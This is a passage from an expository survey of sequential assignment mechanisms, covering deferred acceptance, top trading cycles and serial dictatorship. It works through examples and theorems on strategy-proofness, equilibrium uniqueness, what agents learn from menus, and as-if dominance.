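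For example, suppose that in the DA mechanism agent 3, whose ranking is a, b, c, picks b first by mistake. Agent 1 has also picked b and has higher priority for it, so agent 3 must choose again from a, c and the null object. If agent 2's ranking is a, b, c, then agent 3 gets c whether she picks a or c. If agent 2's ranking is a, c, b, then agent 3 gets whichever of the two she picks. Picking a is therefore never worse than picking c, so she doesn't need to know agent 2's ranking.

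The proof relies on the others' honesty only where the same T₋ᵢ appears in both x and y. If some agent j would pick one object when i is honest and another when i lies, the two continuations may correspond to different rankings for j. Strategy-proofness only compares an agent's reports while everybody else's are held fixed, so straightforward play is not necessarily a dominant strategy. Whether an agent can react in this way depends on what she learns about the others' picks.

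### The converse

If f is not strategy-proof, then at some profile P, some agent i does better by reporting a false ranking P′ᵢ to the direct mechanism. In any PAO mechanism that sequentializes f, she can pick as an honest agent with ranking P′ᵢ would. If the others are honest, she gets fᵢ(P′ᵢ, P₋ᵢ), which she prefers to what she would get by picking honestly. So straightforward play isn't an equilibrium. If f is not monotonically discoverable, Theorem 1 shows that no PAO mechanism sequentializes it.

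The incentive argument does not use individual rationality or the canonical menus, and it makes little use of the rule that agents receive their last pick. Mackenzie and Zhou independently proved the corresponding result for their wider class of menu mechanisms. In that class, strategy-proofness is enough because every rule has a menu mechanism.

### The Boston rule as a picking game

The Boston rule is discoverable but not strategy-proof. In the three-agent example, agent 2 has the highest priority for b and gains by picking it first instead of her favourite, a. This also changes what the others get.

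| First picks | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 picks b, 2 picks a, 3 picks a (all honest) | b | c | a |
| 1 picks b, 2 picks b, 3 picks a | c | b | a |
| 1 picks a, 2 picks b, 3 picks a | a | b | c |

Agent 2's false pick leaves agent 1 with c. If agent 1 expects this, she can start by picking a, where she has the highest priority, and agent 3 gets c instead.

At that point nobody can gain by changing her picks. Agent 1 would lose b to agent 2 if she picked it, agent 2 would lose a to agent 1, and agent 3 would get neither a nor b. The mechanism correctly applied the Boston rule to what the agents claimed to want, but the result, 1-a, 2-b, 3-c, isn't the Boston allocation for their true preferences and happens to be the DA allocation.

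The earlier four-object rule is the opposite case, strategy-proof but not discoverable.

### Do all non-bossy rules qualify?

The four-object rule is bossy. Strategy-proofness and non-bossiness together guarantee discoverability for Pareto-efficient rules, but not in general. Bó and Hakimov claim the general result in a footnote, arguing that the strategy-proof, non-bossy rules are exactly Pycia and Ünver's trading cycles rules, which can be written as generalized DA procedures. However, Pycia and Ünver's 2017 characterization also assumes Pareto efficiency.

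One counterexample has three agents and three objects. Object x has one seat, and y and z have three each. An agent's fallback is her favourite among y, z and the null object. The rule lets an agent have x only if the other two agents' fallbacks meet a certain condition.

| Agent | She may have x if |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2's fallback is y and 3's is z |
| 2 | 3's fallback is y and 1's is z |
| 3 | 1's fallback is y and 2's is z |

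Each agent receives x if she may have it and prefers it to her fallback, and otherwise receives her fallback. The rule is individually rational because a fallback is never worse than the null object. It is strategy-proof because an agent's own report has no effect on whether she may have x.

It is also non-bossy. An agent who doesn't receive x receives her fallback, so any change in her fallback changes her own assignment. An agent who receives x can change her fallback and keep x, but this doesn't affect the others. For example, if agent 3 receives x, then agent 2's fallback is z, which rules out giving x to agent 1, and agent 1's fallback is y, which rules out giving x to agent 2. Both hold whatever agent 3's fallback is.

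Suppose all three agents rank x first and pick it. The mechanism can't reject any of them, because each would receive x for some combination of fallbacks. It can't stop there either, because at most one of them can have x. Finding out their fallbacks would require taking x away from an agent who might be entitled to it under the rule. So no PAO mechanism can implement this rule, even though it is strategy-proof and non-bossy, and hence group strategy-proof by Pápai's theorem.

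The rule is inefficient because it sometimes wastes x. If all three agents rank x first and have y as their fallback, the rule lets nobody have x, so its seat stays empty. Nobody would design a school system like this, and the footnote's conclusion holds for efficient rules such as TTC and serial dictatorship. But a designer whose rule is inefficient because of an unusual constraint would have to check discoverability separately.

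### When honesty is the only equilibrium

Theorem 2 says that honest picking is an equilibrium, but there might be others. Bó and Hakimov prove two results that exclude other perfect ex-post equilibria in the canonical PAO mechanism. The first (Proposition 2) applies to individually rational, strategy-proof and monotonically discoverable rules that also satisfy *resource monotonicity*. If a change in one agent's report leaves her with nothing, this condition says, nobody else may be worse off than before. In symbols, if fᵢ(P′ᵢ, P₋ᵢ) is the null object, then

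fⱼ(P′ᵢ, P₋ᵢ) Rⱼ fⱼ(P)

for every other agent j. Serial dictatorship satisfies this, because an agent who takes nothing leaves at least as much for those who come after her. So do some variants in which a choice uses up more than one object. In Bó and Hakimov's example, the objects are software packages, and whenever an agent with a hearing disability chooses a multimedia program, a transcription program comes with it and is no longer available to others.

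DA is not resource monotonic. If agent 3 in the three-agent example wants nothing, agent 1 gets b and agent 2 gets a. If agent 3 instead reports that a is her only acceptable object, she displaces agent 2 from a, agent 2 displaces agent 1 from b, and agent 1 displaces agent 3 from a. Agent 3 still gets nothing, but the other two each lose their favourite. Proposition 3 therefore treats DA separately and shows that straightforward play is the unique perfect ex-post equilibrium of the canonical DA mechanism, whatever the capacities and priorities.

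TTC isn't resource monotonic either. In the example, agent 2 gets a by trading with agent 1. If agent 1 reports that nothing is acceptable and leaves, a points to agent 3, who takes it, and agent 2 is left with b. Neither proposition covers TTC, so we know that honesty is an equilibrium for that rule but not whether it is the only one.

The proofs work backwards from the last possible round, where picks are final and each agent must therefore pick her favourite. Now take an earlier round, and suppose that in equilibrium everyone picks honestly afterwards, but that an agent picks o′ in this round although she prefers another object o* on her menu. An ex-post equilibrium has to work for every preference profile, including one in which the other agents find everything they could still be offered unacceptable. Under that profile they take nothing more, so our agent keeps whatever she picks now.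 She ends up with o′ when she could have had o*, so picking o′ can't be part of an equilibrium.

Other agents who choose in the same round complicate this slightly. They want none of the objects, but picking one wouldn't harm them if they were sure to lose it. Under a resource monotonic rule, agents who end up with nothing can't make our agent worse off by picking objects. Under DA, such an agent could only pick o′ and lose it to our agent, since any other pick would leave somebody with an object she doesn't want. If our agent picked o* instead, she would be the only one to pick it and would keep it.

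This argument depends on the possibility that agents find no object acceptable. Without it, uniqueness can fail even with two agents and two objects. Suppose the mechanism is serial dictatorship, agent 1 comes before agent 2, and both agents always find both objects acceptable. Agent 2 then gets the object agent 1 leaves, whichever one she picks first. If agent 1 might decline both objects, agent 2 has a reason to pick her favourite first, because she might get to keep it.

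Uniqueness of the equilibrium also depends on the canonical menus. Suppose the first menu includes a college that would never admit a certain student because she lacks a required qualification. Whether she picks the college and is rejected or skips it makes no difference to her or anybody else, so there is more than one equilibrium. The canonical menu avoids this by leaving that college out. Mackenzie and Zhou's version of DA removes only past picks from its menus, so according to Bó and Hakimov, it does not have a unique equilibrium. Bó and Hakimov had earlier proved uniqueness for picking under DA in *The Iterative Deferred Acceptance Mechanism*, using an additional assumption about behaviour.

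These propositions concern equilibria that hold for every profile of preferences. They don't rule out the dishonest equilibria that Schummer and Velez study, in which agents have only beliefs about each other's preferences.

### Known preferences, and why picks must be tentative

Agents who know one another's exact preferences have more scope for strategy because they can fit their play to that preference profile. The usual solution concept is then subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which strategies are mutual best responses after every history for that one profile. *Subgame Perfect Equilibria Under the Deferred Acceptance Algorithm* (Kawase and Bando, 2019) studies DA in this setting. According to Bó and Hakimov, it shows that when agents run DA by picking and have perfect information, the DA allocation is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome. This uniqueness is weaker than in Proposition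 3 because agents might reach that outcome through dishonest picks.

The result depends on picks being tentative. *Subgame Perfect Equilibria of Sequential Matching Games* (Kawase, Yamaguchi and Yokoi, 2018) analyses a job market in which firms make offers one after another and a worker must accept or reject each offer immediately and permanently. The workers respond to offers instead of picking from menus, but as in DA, each would like to hold one job while waiting for a better one. Its example has three jobs and three workers who all know the rankings and the order of offers. Job p₁ makes its offer first, then p₂ goes through its list, then p₃.

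| Job | Offers to, in order | Worker | Prefers, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | q₁ | q₁ | p₂, p₁ |
| p₂ | q₂, q₁, q₃ | q₂ | p₃, p₂ |
| p₃ | q₃, q₂ | q₃ | p₂, p₃ |

Worker q₁ must decide whether to accept p₁ before she knows whether p₂, which she prefers, will make her an offer. Suppose she turns p₁ down. Worker q₂ then gets an offer from p₂. Although q₂ would rather have p₃, if she rejects p₂, q₁ takes p₂, q₃ takes p₃, and nothing is left for her. So q₂ accepts p₂, and q₁ ends up unemployed. To avoid this, q₁ accepts p₁. But once q₁ has left the market, q₂ can safely reject p₂, because q₃ will take it and p₃ will then make q₂ an offer.

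The outcome is q₁-p₁, q₂-p₃, q₃-p₂. It is unstable because q₁ prefers p₂ to her own job and p₂ ranks her above q₃. If workers could hold offers tentatively, each would hold the first offer she got, and the result would be q₁-p₁, q₂-p₂, q₃-p₃, the only stable matching.

Every such game has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, but the workers have trouble finding it. Kawase and colleagues prove that deciding whether the first worker should accept is easy for a computer if all the jobs' lists, or all the workers' lists, have at most two entries. With up to three entries on both sides, the problem is already PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists expect no efficient algorithm for it. Straightforward play needs no such calculation. For every preference profile in the job market, some order of offers leads to the workers' best stable matching. A central authority could choose that order, but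 it would first have to get the workers to reveal their preferences.

### Several objects per agent

So far each agent has received only one object. If agents receive several, picking one's favourite may no longer be optimal, even with two agents and three objects. Suppose the agents pick in the order 1, 2, 1. Agent 1 ranks the objects a, b, c, and agent 2 ranks them b, c, a.

| Agent 1's plan | First turn | Second turn | Third turn | Agent 1 has |
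|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the favourite | 1 takes a | 2 takes b | 1 takes c | a and c |
| Take b first | 1 takes b | 2 takes c | 1 takes a | a and b |

Agent 2 is honest in both cases. Agent 1 gains by taking b first because agent 2 likes a least, so agent 1 can still take a on the third turn. Agent 1 could not get both objects in a PAO mechanism, where an agent who picks b and keeps it gives up a.

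Aziz, Goldberg and Walsh (2017) note in *Equilibria in Sequential Allocation* that such picking sequences have long been known to be manipulable unless each agent takes all her turns in a row. With the order 1, 1, 2, agent 1 would simply take a and b. Their example adds a fourth object, d, which both agents rank last, and a fourth turn, which goes to agent 2. When both agents play optimally, agent 1 again starts with b.

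For two agents, we can find the optimal play by working backwards. The agent with the last turn gets the object that the other agent likes least, because the other agent can always avoid it. We then remove that object and repeat with the turn before. In the three-object example, agent 1 has the last turn and gets agent 2's least favourite, a. Agent 2 has the second turn and gets c, which agent 1 likes less than b. That leaves b for the first turn. When the number of agents is not bounded, finding the optimal play is PSPACE-hard.

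The outcome can also depend on whether agents take turns or submit rankings at the start. Harvard Business School, which allocates courses by a picking sequence, asks each student for one ranked list and then makes the picks for them. Aziz and colleagues show that the version with lists always has a "bluff equilibrium", in which every agent reports the objects in the order honest agents would have taken them. In our example, both agents report a, b, c. Agent 2's report is false, but because of it agent 1 would lose a if she took b first. So agent 1 gets a and c, the same as under honesty. When the agents take turns instead, agent 2 can't commit to taking a. Once agent 1 has taken b, agent 2 prefers c to a, and agent 1 knows this. The two procedures can therefore lead to different allocations even when agents play optimally in both.

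One way to restore the incentive to be truthful is to break the problem into parts in which each agent receives a single object. *Booster draft mechanisms for multi-object assignment* (Caspari, 2026) divides the objects into sets called boosters, each with as many objects as there are agents. When an agent's turn comes, she receives her highest-ranked remaining object from each booster. Caspari assumes responsive preferences, meaning that replacing an object in an agent's bundle with one she likes better always improves the bundle. If the order of turns is fixed in advance, each booster works like a serial dictatorship, and no agent can gain by reporting a false ranking. However, an agent can't receive two objects from the same booster, even if they are her two favourites.

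## Theory: what agents may learn about each other's choices

Straightforward play in a PAO mechanism is safe for an agent only if the others pick honestly, whereas a truthful ranking in a strategy-proof direct mechanism is safe whatever they do. Whether a series of picks can be equally safe depends mostly on what agents learn about each other during play.

### Copying another agent's pick

Mackenzie and Zhou illustrate the difficulty using serial dictatorship with two agents and two objects, a and b. Agent 1 comes first in the order, so the obvious procedure asks only her to choose. Suppose instead that agent 2 first names an object in public. Agent 1 then picks either object and keeps it, and agent 2 gets the other.

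If agent 1 picks her favourite, agent 2's choice changes nothing, so honesty is an equilibrium for all preferences. But agent 1 could also copy agent 2. Suppose both agents prefer a.

| Agent 2 names | Agent 2 gets if agent 1 is honest | Agent 2 gets if agent 1 copies |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | b |
| b | b | a |

If agent 1 copies agent 2's choice, agent 2 gains by naming the object she likes less. Agent 1 can lose her own favourite by copying, so she would not copy in an ex-post equilibrium. But a dominant strategy for agent 2 must be optimal even if agent 1 copies.

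Hiding agent 2's pick from agent 1 solves the problem, because agent 1 must then pick a or b without responding to what agent 2 picked. Agent 2 therefore loses nothing by being honest.

Secrecy doesn't always work, because a menu can reveal a private pick. Suppose there are three objects and agent 2 privately picks one. Agent 1 first chooses between the other two, and then between the object she chose and the one agent 2 picked. If she chooses honestly, she gets her favourite, as intended. But she can tell from her first menu which object agent 2 picked, and she can take that object to spite agent 2. Mackenzie and Zhou give a three-object example with the same flaw.

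### When straightforward play is dominant

In a menu mechanism, agents choose one after another from menus of their possible assignments, and the final assignment can depend on the whole history. Mackenzie and Zhou identify two properties that protect honest agents.

A menu mechanism is non-repeating if, for each agent, either the objects she has picked never return to her menu, or the objects she has passed over never return. PAO mechanisms have the first property.

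The other property is reaction-proofness. Suppose agent i could play in either of two ways while everyone else's strategies stay fixed, and another agent j has made the same number of choices in both cases. The mechanism is reaction-proof if, whenever j can tell the two cases apart when she chooses again, i's assignment is already settled in at least one of them. The copying example fails this condition because agent 1 sees whether agent 2 named a or b while agent 2's assignment is still open in both cases.

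The conclusion that Mackenzie and Zhou draw from these properties is stronger than ordinary dominance. A strategy sᵢ is everywhere-dominant if

Oᵢ(h; sᵢ, t₋ᵢ) Rᵢ Oᵢ(h; s′ᵢ, t₋ᵢ)

for every history h at which i chooses, every other strategy s′ᵢ and all strategies t₋ᵢ of the other agents. A perfect ex-post equilibrium requires this only when the others play honestly from h on. Everywhere-dominance also covers histories that begin with i's own mistakes, and i need not know which history she is in.

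Their two main theorems differ in what they assume about preferences and about the rule.

| | Theorem 1 | Theorem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Every strict ranking is possible; ties may also occur | Every strict ranking is possible; no ties |
| Rule | Strategy-proof | Group strategy-proof |
| Menu mechanism | Non-repeating and reaction-proof | Non-repeating and reaction-proof |
| Straightforward play | Breaks ties consistently and leads to the rule's allocation | Leads to the rule's allocation |
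| Conclusion | Straightforward play is everywhere-dominant | The same, and every everywhere-dominant equilibrium leads to the rule's allocation |

The proof of Theorem 1 replaces opponents who play arbitrary strategies with honest ones. Suppose that agent i could gain by deviating against some strategies of the others. If an opponent j can't tell whether i has deviated, she makes the same picks either way, and an honest agent with some ranking would make those picks too. If j can tell, then i's assignment is already settled either when i is honest or when i deviates, and j's picks in that case can't affect it. Only her picks in the other case matter, and an honest agent with some ranking would make those as well. An honest agent with that ranking can therefore replace j without changing what i gets from honesty or from deviating. After we replace every opponent this way, i still gains by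 deviating against honest agents, which contradicts the equilibrium result.

Theorem 1 fails if we drop any one of its assumptions, although some mechanisms that violate an assumption still make truthful play a dominant strategy. Theorem 2 applies to serial dictatorship and TTC. DA isn't group strategy-proof, so only Theorem 1 covers it.

Mackenzie and Zhou also show that when all picks are public and agents know each other's preferences, every subgame-perfect equilibrium leads to the rule's allocation if the rule is group strategy-proof and the menus are non-repeating. The copying example meets these conditions. In such an equilibrium, agent 1 copies only if copying gets her what she wants anyway.

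Choosing from menus also protects privacy. Under the direct mechanism, an observer who sees every report learns everyone's full ranking. Mackenzie and Zhou prove that an observer who sees every choice in a menu mechanism never learns more than this. If the agents in a serial dictatorship pick in turn, the observer learns nothing beyond the allocation.

### Deferred acceptance and the clock

In Mackenzie and Zhou's version of DA, an agent's menu leaves out only the options she has already picked. The mechanism is private, meaning that each agent sees only her own menus. Because these menus depend only on her own picks, the mechanism is also reaction-proof.

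An agent who loses her pick learns that others with a better claim want the object. But an agent who keeps her pick has no choice to make, so she never faces two situations she could treat differently. A student doesn't even need to know how many other students there are, the order in which they choose, or the schools' priorities.

This assumes that she can't learn anything from the timing. Mackenzie and Zhou suggest thinking of a private mechanism as an app that occasionally notifies its users. If the app works in rounds and users can count them, honesty is no longer dominant, even though the menus stay the same. The three-agent example from the earlier sections shows this. The priorities are 1, 3, 2 at a; 2, 1, 3 at b; and 3, 1, 2 at c. Agent 3's ranking is a, b, c. Agent 2 honestly picks a and then b. Agent 1 picks b first, then a if she loses b in round 2, but c if she loses it in round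 3.

| Round | Agent 3 honestly starts with a | Agent 3 starts with b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 loses a to 3 | 3 loses b to 1 |
| 2 | 2 picks b, 1 loses it | 3 picks a, 2 loses it |
| 3 | 1 picks a, 3 loses it | 2 picks b, 1 loses it |
| 4 | 3 picks b and is too low in priority | 1 picks c |
| 5 | 3 picks c | – |
| Agent 3 gets | c | a |

Agent 1 sees the same menus in both columns. Only the round in which she loses b differs, and she uses that difference to reward agent 3 for a false first pick. If she couldn't count rounds, she would have to plan the same second pick for both cases. An organiser who publishes results on fixed days can't easily keep this information from applicants, though agent 1 would need to know a lot about the others to use it.

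### Top trading cycles and the order of play

An agent's menu in TTC can't depend only on her own picks, because objects disappear when other agents trade. Suppose three agents each own a house, numbered after its owner. They point to houses one at a time, and the owner of the house just pointed to goes next if she hasn't yet pointed to one herself. Agent 1 ranks the houses 2, 3, 1. Agent 3 likes her own house best and takes it as soon as she can. Agent 2 plans to keep her own house if house 3 is still on her menu, and to point to house 1 if it isn't.

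If agent 1 truthfully points to house 2, her favourite, agent 2 goes next, sees that all three houses are available and keeps her own. Agent 1 then points to house 3, but agent 3 keeps it, so agent 1 keeps her own house too. If agent 1 instead points to house 3 first, agent 3 keeps it and leaves. Agent 1 then points to house 2, agent 2 sees that house 3 has gone and points to house 1, and the two trade, so agent 1 gets her favourite by pointing to another house first. Agent 2 is never shown where agent 1 pointed, but she can infer it from the order of play.

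Mackenzie and Zhou avoid this with a "simple order", in which the next to choose is always the lowest-numbered agent who hasn't chosen yet or whose chosen object has left. In the example, agent 2 then follows agent 1 in either case and sees all three houses.

Until an agent completes a trade, her picks can't change which of the other agents trade. With a simple order, they can't change the sequence in which the others choose either, so the others see the same menus whatever she picks. If two different ways of picking lead to different menus for the others, she must have completed a trade under at least one of them by the time the menus differ. Her assignment in that case is already settled, which is what reaction-proofness requires.

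### What canonical menus give away

Bó and Hakimov's canonical menus also leave out objects that an agent can no longer get, so she can learn about other agents from her menu. Under DA, if an object she has never picked is missing, she can infer that agents with higher priority hold all its places.

This can destroy dominance, as an example with four agents and four objects shows. Each object has one copy.

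| Object | Priority order |
|---|---|
| a | 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| b | 3, 1, 2, 4 |
| c | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
| d | 4, 2, 1, 3 |

Agent 1's ranking is a, b, c, d. Agent 4 picks d and keeps it. Agent 3 picks c and, if she loses it, b. Agent 2 starts with d, which she is bound to lose to agent 4. She then picks a if b is on her menu, and c if it isn't.

| | Agent 1 honestly starts with a | Agent 1 starts with b |
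|---|---|---|
| Agent 2's second menu | a, b, c, null | a, c, null |
| Agent 2 picks | a, which agent 1 loses | c, which agent 3 loses |
| Next pick | 1 picks b | 3 picks b, which agent 1 loses |
| Last pick | – | 1 picks a |
| Agent 1 gets | b | a |

Agent 1 gets her favourite only if she first picks something else. When she holds b, it disappears from agent 2's menu because agent 2 has lower priority for b. Agent 1's assignment is still open at that moment in both columns, so the canonical mechanism isn't reaction-proof.

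If menus dropped only past picks, agent 2 would see a, b, c and the null object in both cases. She loses d in round 1 either way, so even knowing the round wouldn't help her tell the cases apart. She would have to make the same pick in both, and agent 1 would have no reason to lie. Under DA, canonical menus therefore reveal more, and the extra information affects incentives.

A designer therefore has to choose between making honesty dominant and making it the only perfect ex-post equilibrium of DA. Canonical menus make it the only such equilibrium. Longer menus make it dominant if there is no clock, but may require applicants to make more picks. For a large admissions system, the shorter canonical menus seem more useful, because Agent 2's trick requires her to know how a chain of refusals will run through the other agents, and it gains her nothing.

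### Exact conditions for dominance

Mackenzie and Zhou's conditions are sufficient for truth-telling to be dominant, but not all of them are necessary. Wang and Zheng (2025), in *On the Dominance of Truth-telling in Gradual Mechanisms*, give two conditions that are necessary and sufficient. Their model is also more general, since agents may be indifferent between outcomes and may care about what others get. However, they require only ordinary dominance, not that truth-telling remain optimal after an agent's own mistakes.

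In a gradual mechanism, an agent reports by choosing a set of types, meaning preferences she might have. For instance, picking b from the menu a, b, c amounts to choosing the set of all rankings that put b above a and c. The sets on offer divide up her previous report without overlapping, so she can make it more precise but can't contradict it. The mechanism ends when the reports determine the outcome. With strict preferences, non-repeating menu mechanisms and PAO mechanisms are special cases.

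Wang and Zheng use three operations to relate such a mechanism to the direct one:

- *Splitting* makes an agent reveal something more at the end, when it no longer affects the outcome.
- *Coalescing* merges two successive choices of an agent who learns nothing between them.
- *Illuminating* lets an agent distinguish two situations that previously looked the same to her.

Any gradual mechanism can be turned into the direct mechanism for the same rule by splitting, coalescing and the reverse of illuminating, which takes information away. Splitting and coalescing never affect dominance, so if honesty is dominant in the direct mechanism but not in the gradual one, an illumination must be the cause.

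Suppose an illumination lets agent i find out whether agent j has reported θⱼ or θ′ⱼ. It is *incentive-preserving* if j, when her true type is θⱼ, satisfies

f(θᵢ, θⱼ, …) Rⱼ f(θ′ᵢ, θ′ⱼ, …)

for all reports θᵢ and θ′ᵢ that i could still make. The dots stand for the remaining agents, whose strategies are the same on both sides. Agent j must like the result of honesty at least as much as the result of lying, even if i responds differently to the two. Wang and Zheng's Theorem 1 states that honesty is dominant in a gradual mechanism for a strategy-proof rule if and only if every illumination is incentive-preserving in some chain of operations that leads to the direct mechanism.

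In the copying example, showing agent 2's pick to agent 1 is an illumination. Suppose agent 2 prefers a. She gets b if both agents report that they prefer a, and she gets a if both report b. The inequality therefore fails, and truthful play is no longer dominant under the illumination.

Other illuminations are harmless. Wang and Zheng's example has two voters and three candidates, L, M and R. The rule elects L if both voters report L, R if both report R, and M otherwise. Voter 2 may safely learn whether voter 1 has reported M, because if so, M wins whatever voter 2 reports.

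Their second condition, reaction-proofness, avoids the chain of operations. It compares only situations in which an agent i has just learned something new after making the same report. A gradual mechanism is reaction-proof if, for any two such situations that differ because of j's behaviour, j likes the result of honesty at least as much as the result of lying, whatever i now does. The strategies of the remaining agents are again held fixed. By Theorem 2, honesty is dominant for a strategy-proof rule if and only if the mechanism is reaction-proof.

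This version can hold even when nothing is settled yet. Wang and Zheng describe four voters who each favour either end of a line of candidates, A, B, C, D, E. Those at one end rank them in this order, and those at the other rank them in reverse. The rule elects A if all four report the A end, B if three do, C if two do, and so on down to E. Now let voter 3 see voter 1's report before making her own. If voters 2 and 4 report the A end, voter 1's possible results are these:

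| Voter 1 reports | Winner if voter 3 reports the A end | Winner if voter 3 reports the E end |
|---|---|---|
| The A end | A | B |
| The E end | B | C |

Whatever voter 1's true preference, the worst outcome for them after an honest report is as good as the best outcome after a lie. The same holds for the other reports of voters 2 and 4. Voter 3 can react, but one vote can at most cancel voter 1's honest report. This mechanism would fail a condition of Mackenzie and Zhou's kind, because the result is still undecided after either report by voter 1.

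Wang and Zheng also define strong reaction-proofness, which carries that kind of condition over to gradual mechanisms. Agent j must be indifferent among all outcomes that are still possible in at least one of the two situations. Their Theorem 3 shows that strong reaction-proofness implies the weaker condition. The strong condition is easier to check, and they use it to prove dominance for a TTC procedure in which agents answer different kinds of question in three stages. They also apply it to an ascending auction. Bidders may learn all decisions made at earlier prices, but they may see who has stayed in at the current price only after two bidders have done so. Dominance would fail if they learned anything more.

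### When only a simultaneous procedure will do

Wang and Zheng's Proposition 7 identifies the rules for which honesty cannot remain dominant if any agent learns something about the others before she has finished reporting. In the smallest case where an agent could react to such information, agent i has only two types left to choose between and learns only which of two groups the others' combined types belong to. A rule is of this kind if and only if every such case would give some other agent a reason to lie.

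In symbols, take any two types θᵢ¹ and θᵢ² of any agent i, and any division of the others' type profiles into two non-empty groups. There must be an agent j with types θⱼ¹ and θⱼ² that put the profile in the first and the second group respectively, the remaining types being the same, such that

f(θⱼᵏ, θᵢˡ, …) Pⱼ f(θⱼ³⁻ᵏ, θᵢ³⁻ˡ, …)

for some k and l equal to 1 or 2, where Pⱼ is the strict preference of type θⱼ³⁻ᵏ. This type of agent j would rather pretend to be the other one if i responded in the right way.

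In a small rule of this kind, agent 1 can get a or b, and agent 2 can get c or d. Agent 1 receives her favourite if agent 2 reports that she prefers c, and nothing otherwise. Likewise, agent 2 receives her favourite only if agent 1 reports that she prefers a. The rule is strategy-proof because an agent's report doesn't affect whether she gets an object, only which one. But if agent 2 learns agent 1's report first, she can report c when agent 1 reports b, and d when agent 1 reports a. An agent 1 who prefers a then gets nothing if she is honest and b if she lies. The same problem arises if agent 1 learns agent 2's report first, so each must report without knowing the other's report.

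If the condition fails, Wang and Zheng construct a procedure that uses the harmless opportunity. Agent i waits until the others have reported before distinguishing between two of her types, and she learns which group the others' types fall into. This information may be trivial, so the proposition establishes whether any information is compatible with dominance, but not whether that information is useful.

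### Giving up dominance for transparency

Some designers might prefer to let agents see more of earlier moves, even if honesty is then only an ex-post equilibrium. Nagel and Saitto (2025) analyse this choice in *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*. They call one mechanism more transparent than another if both have the same possible moves and outcomes but agents in the first can observe more about earlier moves.

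Nagel and Saitto see two advantages in transparency. An agent who knows more about what has happened has fewer possibilities to consider, and she can recognise more of her bad moves without reasoning case by case. She can also notice more easily if the organiser breaks the rules. The drawback is that honesty usually stops being dominant. They prove that if honesty is dominant but wouldn't be obviously dominant with all moves public, then some more transparent version of the mechanism makes it only an ex-post equilibrium.

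They don't think that every ex-post equilibrium is good enough. Their proposed middle ground starts from *coarse* behaviour, in which an agent acts as if the mechanism were static and doesn't respond to what she observes about the others. Formally, she uses only strategies that would still be available with the least information that the sequence of moves allows. A mechanism is *as-if dominant* if it meets two conditions:

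1. Each agent has at least one strategy that is best against all coarse behaviour of the others.
2. Every combination of such strategies is an ex-post equilibrium.

In the copying example, always picking a and always picking b are coarse strategies for agent 1, but copying isn't. If agent 1 plays a coarse strategy, agent 2's pick doesn't matter, so either pick is optimal for her. Agent 1's only optimal strategy is to pick her favourite. Combining this strategy with either of agent 2's picks gives an ex-post equilibrium, and the public procedure is as-if dominant although it isn't dominant.

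The second condition excludes some implausible equilibria. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a dollar, and the other either accepts or rejects the proposal, leaving both with nothing. If the second player's answer can't depend on the proposal, the first player should demand the whole dollar. But the second player loses nothing by rejecting a share of zero, so two strategies that each pass the first condition can together fail to form an equilibrium. In experiments, proposers also worry about rejection.

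Nagel and Saitto's Theorem 1 shows that every dominant-strategy mechanism is as-if dominant, and that every as-if dominant strategy profile is an ex-post equilibrium in which nobody uses a dominated strategy. Under such a profile, an agent who overlooks that others may react to her choices thinks her strategy is dominant. She never observes anything that refutes her view of the others, because any history she encounters could have resulted from some coarse behaviour on their part. A more sophisticated agent has no reason to deviate either, even if she suspects that some of the others are naive.

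They apply this to both main allocation rules. In their sequential DA, students apply in rounds and see only their own provisional place after each round. Theorem 5 states that honesty is the unique as-if dominant strategy. In their model, the schools' priorities are drawn at random and students never see them, so no student can safely skip a school she likes. Nagel and Saitto note that honesty is only an ex-post equilibrium here, which fits the example with the clock. Agent 1's plan in that example depends on the round in which she loses b, so it isn't coarse.

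Theorem 6 gives the same result for sequential TTC, in which all unassigned agents point at once and learn the outcome of every round. Nagel and Saitto say that honesty isn't dominant in this version, but that depends on what agents learn. Agents can react to each other's picks if they see who pointed to whom. But if they see only completed trades, and each pick stands until its object is taken, an agent who hasn't traded yet can't have influenced what anyone has seen. Mackenzie and Zhou's argument then applies, and honesty is dominant.

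Theorem 7 gives conditions under which an as-if dominant mechanism can also be solved by repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if another is never worse and sometimes better. Deleting these strategies for all agents may make others dominated, and in these mechanisms the process leaves only one strategy for each agent. Sequential DA and sequential TTC both meet the conditions, and the remaining strategy is honesty. Sophisticated agents can therefore work out that they should be honest without assuming that everybody else is, although they have to reason through several steps about what others will rule out.

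The best evidence that transparency can be worthwhile even when it means truthfulness is no longer a dominant strategy comes from auctions. Nagel and Saitto cite a 2009 experiment by John Kagel and Dan Levin, in which bidders competed for two identical units. In the first 12 auctions, bids on the more valuable unit were truthful 18% of the time with sealed bids, 43% in an ascending auction that hid when others reduced their demand, and 83% in an ascending auction that showed it. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in the first two formats but not in the third. The two ascending auctions differ only in what bidders see, so the information itself seems to have helped.

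The case is weaker for DA. Experiments have found more honesty in sequential DA than in the direct version, and Nagel and Saitto attribute this to transparency. But students learn little about each other in sequential DA, and they also pick one option at a time instead of submitting a full ranking. Bó and Hakimov think this simpler task explains the improvement. Comparing the two procedures can't separate these explanations.

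As-if dominance protects agents who never think about others' reactions and agents who trust the others to play sensibly. It guarantees nothing to an agent who thinks about reactions and fears spite. She might be right to worry in a committee of five people who know each other, but much less so among thousands of anonymous applicants.

### How much communication dominance can require

Requiring dominant strategies can also greatly increase the communication a procedure needs. *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2020) constructs a rule that an ex-post procedure can implement with few bits of communication, while every dominant-strategy procedure needs exponentially more. The result holds without payments.

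The construction starts with one set of m items, which two players, Alice and Bob, divide into equal halves. Alice cares about only one division. She values one of its halves at 4, the other at 1, and every other half at 0. Bob has a favourite half in every division. The rule gives Bob his favourite half in Alice's division and Alice the other.

In a direct mechanism, Bob would have to say which half he would choose for every possible division. Having Alice name her division and Bob then choose a half is far quicker. Honesty is still a dominant strategy, since Alice gains nothing by naming any other division.

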